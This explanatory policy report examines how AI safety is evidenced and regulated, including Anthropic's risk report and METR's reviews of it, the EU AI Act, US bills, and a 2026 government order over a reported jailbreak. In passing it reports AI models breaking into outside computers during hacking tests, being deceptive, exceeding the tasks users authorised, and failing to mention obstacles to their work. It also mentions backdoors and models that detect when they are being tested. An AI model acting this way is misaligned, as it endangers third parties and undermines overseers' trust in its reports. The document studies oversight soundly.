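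Some faults could go undetected in any practical number of tests. A saboteur with access to training can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Cryptographic methods can make the trigger extremely hard to find. Even without a saboteur, a model that detects when it is being tested can produce misleading results.

The assumption that trials are independent also fails. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to thirty thousand. Failures can also cluster, as Anthropic's four break-ins did, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models would have looked much worse in a sample of only that partner's tests, and a sample without those tests would have contained none of the break-ins.

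A failure might also go unnoticed. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This is reassuring, but the search covered only one kind of misconduct across many models and settings, so 481 million can't be used as n in the formula.

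Finally, conditions change once a system is in use. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record a poor guide to their future safety. This problem is probably worse for general-purpose AI, because people keep giving it new tools and new work.

Engineers in other fields rarely rely on counting trials alone. They also divide a machine into parts and calculate how the parts could fail together. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. Confirming the failure rate of each safeguard takes about 9,000 trials in total, while confirming the combined rate directly would take about 3 billion. An AI developer could try this by having several models screen requests for signs of misuse. But models trained on similar data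 may well be fooled by the same request, which would make them closer to one safeguard than three.

Dalrymple and colleagues would go further and replace most of the counting with proof. They propose that a developer supply a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a program that verifies that the system meets the specification. They compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Such a proof would be excellent evidence of safety for a narrow system, such as one that controls a chemical plant. For a general-purpose assistant, the proof would depend on an accurate mathematical model of everything the assistant could affect, including people, and that model would be very hard to build.

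### METR's review of a "low" risk

Developers judge the largest risks mostly by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, Model 2, that the company uses only internally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains the reasoning in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it might have missed. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much catastrophic harm to expect from it, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. The total risk is the product of these three factors, summed over all the kinds.

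Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. The inputs also depend on one another. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning. The company acknowledges that many of its later claims would fail if this one were false. As with the three safeguards, a single mistake could make several of the numbers wrong at once.

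METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

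The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If a method would probably return "low" whether the risk was low or high, a "low" result is weak evidence. The case for safety then rests mostly on the models' limited abilities. Limited ability is a good reason to call a system safe, but it stops applying when the developer builds a stronger one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already rested partly on what the models of that time could not do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, gave a later model a rating of "very low but not negligible", based partly on weeks of public use without a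 major incident. Model 2 has no such record because the public cannot use it.

By August the rating had moved from "very low" to "low". The two reports define the danger differently, so the comparison is rough. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims supported "very low" and that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

Based on this review, a regulator who had to prove that Anthropic's models were dangerous would have left them in use, while one who expected the company to prove them safe could reasonably have refused to allow them.

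### Have AI developers loosened the word "safety"?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, would object to much of the vocabulary in that exchange. In April 2025 they accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the established terms of safety engineering but weaken what those terms require. International standards define safety as freedom from intolerable risk. They argue that AI developers use the word for alignment, or for tests of what a model can do, without first deciding what risk is tolerable.

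Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case, which in established use is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular environment. Society first sets the limit on risk, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. They found that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set the target, and listed them among the measures for reducing risk. Another published version was meant to support the claim that models would not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but gave no figure and did not define catastrophe. They also object to how the term "red-teaming" is used. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, which is much broader than prompting a model for bad answers.

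They worry most about the armed forces. An officer who reads that a system has a safety case may assume it has met the military standard the phrase normally implies, and approve it for choosing targets.

AI researchers have a partial answer. Dalrymple and colleagues, writing a year earlier, acknowledged using "safety" in the broader sense common in AI, and they too wanted developers to supply quantitative safety cases. Testers also have a reason to assess capabilities without a particular application in mind. If a model cannot help design a pathogen under any conditions they can devise, that is evidence that products built on it cannot either. METR's reviews rely on this kind of inference.

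Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed as speculative the idea that models could act harmfully on their own. The break-ins of 2026 have made that part of their argument outdated. Their definition of safety would cover such behaviour, since it includes any undesirable effect of a system on its surroundings, whatever the cause.

Their complaint about who sets the limits has held up better. In its August report, Anthropic revised two of its own risk thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new wording on research acceptable but worried that the weapons threshold now considered only one route to harm. Mowshowitz would let a company relax its rules on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants this to be much harder when a model is about to cross a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks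 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more of the company's private data than the October review, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

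## Laws and bills that would block or withdraw unsafe systems

Most laws that aim to remove unsafe AI systems first define which systems they cover and what developers must do, then require each system to be tested, and let an official block one that fails until its developer fixes it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most complete example, though many of its requirements do not apply yet.

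### The EU AI Act

The Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices. Companies may sell high-risk systems, including many for hiring, lending, policing and education, if they meet detailed requirements. For chatbots and a few other systems, companies only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems, such as spam filters, have no special requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules.

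A company that wanted to sell a tool for ranking job applicants would go through these steps:

1. The company checks whether its tool is high-risk. The Act lists the purposes that count, and ranking applicants is one of them. A tool that does only a narrow clerical task can escape the list, but not if it profiles people.
2. It takes the required precautions. It must manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it.
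3. It tests the tool, usually without an outside inspector, and signs a declaration that the tool meets the requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with the Great American AI Act, an American draft that would have made assessment by an independent third party compulsory.
4. If a national authority later finds that the tool breaks the rules, it can order the company to fix the tool, stop selling it or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the tool from the national market. Unless another member state or the European Commission objects within three months, the rest of the EU must restrict it too.
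5. The company can put the tool back on sale once it has corrected the fault. If the correction changes the tool substantially, the company must assess it again.

An authority can also act against a product that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The Act therefore treats a product as unsafe if it either fails a specification or poses too much risk, so a gap in the specification need not leave a dangerous product on sale. The weakness is that authorities mostly step in after a product is on the market, and until then they rely on what the company tells them.

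The outright bans cover practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone, and inferring emotions at work or school. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers both systems built to make these images and systems that companies sell without reasonable safeguards against making them. A general image generator with such safeguards can stay on the market, so for most companies the ban works like a safety standard.

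The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add models below this compute threshold to the group, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

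The developer doesn't need approval before releasing the model, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores an order up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but it has less control over what a company does with an unreleased model.

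The same 2026 amendments that added the ban on sexual images also postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse images |
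| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

So the company with the hiring tool has another year to comply, while the makers of the most capable models already face a regulator that can withdraw their products.

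### Three bills in Congress

The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would give the United States a regulator with similar powers. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
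| What release depends on | The government's approval | No binding federal safety standard | Meeting the government's safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Can refuse approval | Can block a dangerous model | Can block a release, or halt a model in an emergency |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The bills would probably differ in how they treat an inconclusive result, such as METR's on Anthropic's models. Under MONITOR, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so doubt would count against the developer. Under FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless the government had grounds to intervene. The SAFE AI Act falls between them, and its treatment of such a result would depend largely on what its standards required a developer to show.

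Schiff has favoured putting outsiders into AI companies for some time. In September, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors" within the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under the MONITOR bill, verification organisations would test models, and the government would decide whether they could be released to the public.

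The **FRONTIER** bill began as a Republican-led compromise. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of FRONTIER, with Trahan among the cosponsors. One of its purposes was to set uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

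The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows roughly how the scheme would work, though the revision may differ in detail. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its duties increase with the size of the company, so a small firm with a dangerous model would get less scrutiny than a large firm with the same one. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period need a verification organisation to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

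The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a strange choice, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a dangerous model could be trained in 2028 with half the computation set by the threshold, the regulator would need Congress to lower it.

The July text also treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster, as Stuart Russell proposes, would almost certainly exclude it. Weighing risks against benefits would allow greater danger to the public as models became more useful, and the people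 who bore the risk might not be the ones who benefited, though the approach is sensible for many other products.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and that happens in certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons or evading control. The break-ins by Anthropic's models fell far short of that threshold. A company might have had to report them, since the text separately lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, but they would not by themselves have shown that the models were too dangerous to release.

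Under the **SAFE AI** bill, testers would examine a model before the company used it internally and again before release. Neither the EU's product rules nor most earlier proposals clearly require testing before internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so a company whose agent broke into a stranger's computers could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties for violations and promises due process for the companies.

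The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would set the bill's limits on capability growth or on what goes into developing models. For example, it might cap the computation a company's AI agents can use to design the next model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Unlike the rest of the bill, these limits would not require the regulator to first find something wrong with a particular model. They are still milder than the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, because CAISI could loosen them as safety methods improved.

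Because of the 18-month delay, companies would not have to meet most of the bill's requirements until July 2028, even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027.

Other proposals in Congress are narrower or still under negotiation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate leaders were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted that the draft would have allowed companies to challenge a block in federal court and would have overridden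 state laws.

A law can also reduce the government's power to block unsafe systems. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The administration currently blocks models under broad national security powers, and a statute that set out when it may do so could also limit those powers.

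### California, New York and Illinois

The states have acted sooner but require less. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law deliberately favours disclosure over control or limits on capabilities, to supply information that later policy will need.

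New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ in details such as deadlines. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York gives them 72 hours.

None of the three appears to give officials direct power to stop a release. California comes closest by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, and the fine is small for a business with billions in revenue.

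The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The AEI report defends this restraint, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. Disclosure within 72 hours lets a federal official intervene sooner than if they read about the incident months later, but it does little if no federal official has the power to intervene.

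### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government issued it under export control powers, which Congress wrote for a different purpose and which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison 2026).

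The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no practical way to separate them from everyone else (*US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed available. *Fortune* reported the shutdown the next day (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and warned other developers that they might need to establish their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

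Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Catenaa's *Anthropic halts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted the company's objection that "a narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards with certain prompts.

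The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a notice that Willison also reproduced, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He said the aims were to align the government and strengthen American leadership in AI, neither of which establishes how safe another developer's model has to be.

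The models went offline the day the order was issued, which was possible because Anthropic hosted them itself. The order was temporary and did not restrict the rest of the industry. But the government stated no standard in advance, gave the company few reasons, and used a rule about nationality to deal with what seems to have been a fault in the safeguards. A foreign researcher inside Anthropic, who might have helped to fix the fault, lost access along with everyone else.

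Anthropic's complaint about proportion has some merit. Outsiders have found jailbreaks in every major model, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, hardly any model could stay in use. But a jailbreak that reliably helped with attacks on critical infrastructure would justify acting within hours. The public cannot tell which kind of jailbreak this case was closer to, because the government never published its finding.

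The approval didn't settle whether the models were safe in other respects. Mythos 5 misbehaved in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test in July, after the approval, though some of the usual safeguards were switched off for the test. A review that starts from one reported jailbreak can easily miss a different problem, which is a reason to test models against a broad standard and not only in response to complaints.

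### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

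OpenAI went through most of the steps of a removal regime without a regulator. It had a standard, its testers found that the model failed it, and it blocked the release before customers depended on the product. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, though in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles to its work. OpenAI's customers therefore waited about a month longer but got a better model than the one it had shelved.

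OpenAI, a commercial developer, gave up a planned launch because of test results, which is some of the best evidence that removal can work before release. It is weaker evidence that companies can be left to do this alone, because OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and could have made an exception. A company with less money, or with a rival about to release something better, might have accepted the same results. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally.

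### Do these regimes act too late?

Hashim and colleagues largely admire the SAFE AI Act but think its biggest problem is the 18-month wait before its standards apply. Several generations of models could appear in that time. Such dates can also slip, as they have in the EU, and the wait begins only when a bill passes. In September, senators of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no progress on legislation, even though the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

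The sponsors can partly reply that the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would be available almost at once, and the June episode suggests that a company can comply with such an order in hours. Writing standards and hiring people who can test against them would take longer. For the first year and a half, then, the government could halt models but would have few rules for doing so, which is close to how it treated Fable 5. The bill would at least limit emergency orders to a serious and immediate danger. Congress could improve the bill by requiring provisional standards within a few months, even if they covered only the clearest dangers.

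Once testing starts, it also has to keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on another blueprint, which would let developers release a model if government testing ran late. It pointed out that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to examine every frontier release. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a backlog would delay releases instead, which is safer but gives companies a reason to lobby for quick approvals. The institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the other two bills.

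The other common complaint is that a regime without binding standards leaves the decision with the developer. Among the federal bills, this complaint applies mainly to FRONTIER. When the July version came out, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, responded in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that competing verifiers accountable for real-world results would do better. The July text provides for such accountability by allowing a verifier to lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

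That arrangement should work well for failures that happen often, because careless verifiers would soon be found out. It is much less convincing for rare disasters. A verifier that approved models with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe would probably keep a clean record for its whole existence, and it would lose its licence only after the harm had happened. Developers would also have reason to prefer a lenient verifier if the law let them choose. For these risks, the government needs to set the minimum safety standard itself, though it can still let verifiers compete over how to test whether models meet it.

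Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the things that binding standards would need to require. Current tests cannot confirm, for example, that a model meets a rule against deceiving its developers. Regulators could begin with requirements that inspectors can check today, such as isolating hacking tests from the internet, monitoring agents' actions, and keeping a working way to shut a model down. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins without anyone having to decide whether the models were safe.

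## What aviation, nuclear power and medicines show, and where the comparison fails

Aircraft makers, reactor operators and drug companies must persuade a regulator that a product is safe enough before they may sell or run it. That takes far more than showing that a hacking test is isolated from the internet, which an inspector can check in an afternoon. Regulators in all three fields keep unsafe products out of use, and people still fly, run reactors and take medicines.

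Many people who want strict rules for AI treat these fields as the model. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate, Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines. Ball, a former White House adviser, co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers more like banks than drug manufacturers. Tegmark got some facts about the older fields wrong, and his mistakes affect what AI regulators could learn from those fields.

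### Aviation

An American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, ranks these failures by severity, and shows that the more severe ones are rarer. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a figure for how rare failures at each level of severity should be.

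| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries, and much more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

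The binding regulation says that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single fault. The figure of 1 in a billion is guidance on what "extremely improbable" means, and a manufacturer that meets it can still fall short of the regulation if experience shows that the failure does happen.

The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which came to one per billion hours for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft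 designed to meet both it and the rule against single faults have turned out acceptably safe.

Nobody could confirm such a figure by test flights alone, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA expects them to look for events that could disable several parts at once, such as a fire, a bird strike or the same maintenance mistake on both engines. Some electronic systems also have too many possible states to test them all. For these, the FAA accepts evidence that the engineers wrote complete and correct requirements and verified that the design meets them. This development process has to be more rigorous where a malfunction would be more serious.

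The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification with a fatal flaw. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed after the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, it had not classed one as catastrophic. If it had, the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

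After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per incident and lets pilots overpower it. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, and required new pilot training. Congress also tightened certification and required manufacturers to document how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond. The 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

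The grounding worked as removal should, but it came one crash too late, even though the industry had a century of experience and its regulator already had an alarming estimate.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, nobody may build or run a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can also shut down an operating plant. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant restarted two years later under new management. Other plants kept running throughout the shutdown.

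The best-known American safety figure for reactors is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. Tegmark told Ball that "the law" requires a company to demonstrate a lower risk than this before it may start building.

That is wrong, at least as the NRC has described the figure. NRC (1997), a staff paper, calls it a subsidiary objective under the Commission's safety goals. The paper also states that the goals do not replace the regulations or define adequate protection, the standard a plant legally has to meet. The goals themselves concern public health. For example, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. NRC (2000) discusses a proposal to make preventing core damage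 a goal in its own right, so it was not one then.

Tegmark was closer to describing actual practice, because companies do have to submit a risk calculation with a new reactor design. But the NRC's policy in the Federal Register (1995) treats such calculations as a complement to traditional engineering rules, such as requirements for backup cooling. A company cannot ignore those rules just because its calculated overall risk is low.

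The record of reactor accidents is a sound reason not to rely on the number alone. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the American guideline would imply about two core-damage accidents. At least five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The guideline never applied to the Soviet or Japanese plants, and five events are too few for a precise estimate. Still, Fukushima shows how a calculation can mislead, because one tsunami flooded backup generators that were supposed to protect several reactors.

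### Medicines and thalidomide

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in laboratories and on animals. If the FDA allows trials in people, the company usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and moves on to hundreds, then often thousands, of patients, comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular illness and dose. It can later withdraw approval if new side effects appear.

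Congress wrote many of these rules because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tegmark told Ball that it had caused more than 100,000 babies in the United States to be born with missing limbs. The FDA's official count was 17 American babies, about half of them affected by drugs from overseas, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. That count was too low, since the writer Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 living survivors. The FDA's worldwide estimate, more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, is still far below Tegmark's figure for the United States alone.

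The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide because the drug never went on sale there. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application in 1960 and refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the manufacturer (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). Woodcock's *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* (1998) explains that the FDA held the drug back over nerve damage in people who took it. The manufacturer's failure to show that the drug was safe was enough to stop it before anyone in America knew about the birth defects.

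The American victims whose mothers got the drug at home mostly owed their injuries to what the manufacturer called clinical trials. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, reports that the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. The FDA counted 624 pregnant women among them, although Tantibanchachai gives a minimum of 207. Many doctors kept no record of who had received the tablets. When the company learned of the birth defects, it at first wrote to only 37 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

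Until 1962, a drug won approval automatically if the FDA failed to object in time. Congress then required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval, prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and give the FDA evidence before testing it on people. The new rules also required patients' consent and proper records. Approvals of new drugs fell from about 46 a year to about 16 over the following decade. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, but others might have helped people. Critics also complained that the rules raised prices and held back research.

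In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide after all, for a painful complication of leprosy. In controlled trials, 70–80% of patients improved, compared with about 25% on a placebo (FDA 1998). Every doctor, pharmacist and patient had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two methods of contraception. The drug later became a treatment for a blood cancer too. In Brazil, where doctors kept prescribing it for leprosy, researchers recorded 33 affected babies between the 1960s and the 1990s (*Teratogens*).

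A permanent ban on thalidomide would have protected those Brazilian children but deprived American patients of a useful treatment. The American controls can work because a pharmacist can count tablets, a doctor can test for pregnancy, and one patient's mistake does not endanger everyone else.

### Proving a negative

Ball disputed Tegmark's account of how certification works. Tegmark wanted AI companies to demonstrate that their systems would not, for example, help terrorists build biological weapons or overthrow the government. Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative, and that the FAA does not make Boeing prove that a plane will never crash. Manufacturers instead affirm specific facts about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine blade has a certain composition and meets a certain standard. Suppliers must also meet standards, including rules on how they manage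 risk internally.

Tegmark agreed with the description but said the government mainly wants to know the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. Companies can then choose their own alloys and suppliers. Ball thought that, in practice, guidelines still steer companies towards some technologies and away from others.

Tegmark and Ball each described part of the system. The FAA does set limits for the aircraft as a whole, as Tegmark said, but manufacturers show that they meet them largely with evidence about parts, as Ball said. Manufacturers are not entirely free to choose their methods, because the rules forbid any design in which one fault could bring down the plane, however unlikely they calculate that fault to be. Evidence about parts is also not enough on its own. The danger in the MAX came from how the sensor, the software and the pilots affected one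 another, and the regulation requires engineers to assess systems together as well as separately.

Medicines fit Ball's description less well. The FDA checks ingredients and factories, but the main evidence comes from giving the whole drug to patients and measuring what happens. Doctors used lithium and paracetamol for decades with little idea of how they worked.

Manufacturers in all these fields show that harm is rare enough under stated conditions, not that it is impossible. An AI developer could do the same. It might claim, for instance, that a model with certain tools tries to break into outside computers less than once in 10,000 tasks. Ball asked the more difficult question of what claims anyone could make about systems as general as today's models.

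### Would the same methods work for AI?

The older regimes rely on five conditions, though none of the three fields meets all of them perfectly.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specification | Limits for each severity of failure | Engineering rules and health goals | A stated illness, dose and group of patients |
| Understood mechanisms | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
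| Bounded harm | People on board and on the ground nearby | Possibly a whole region, for decades | Patients and their children |
| Power to withdraw | Regulators can ground a fleet within days | The regulator can order a shutdown, but the fuel still needs cooling | The FDA can end sales, but tablets stay in cupboards |
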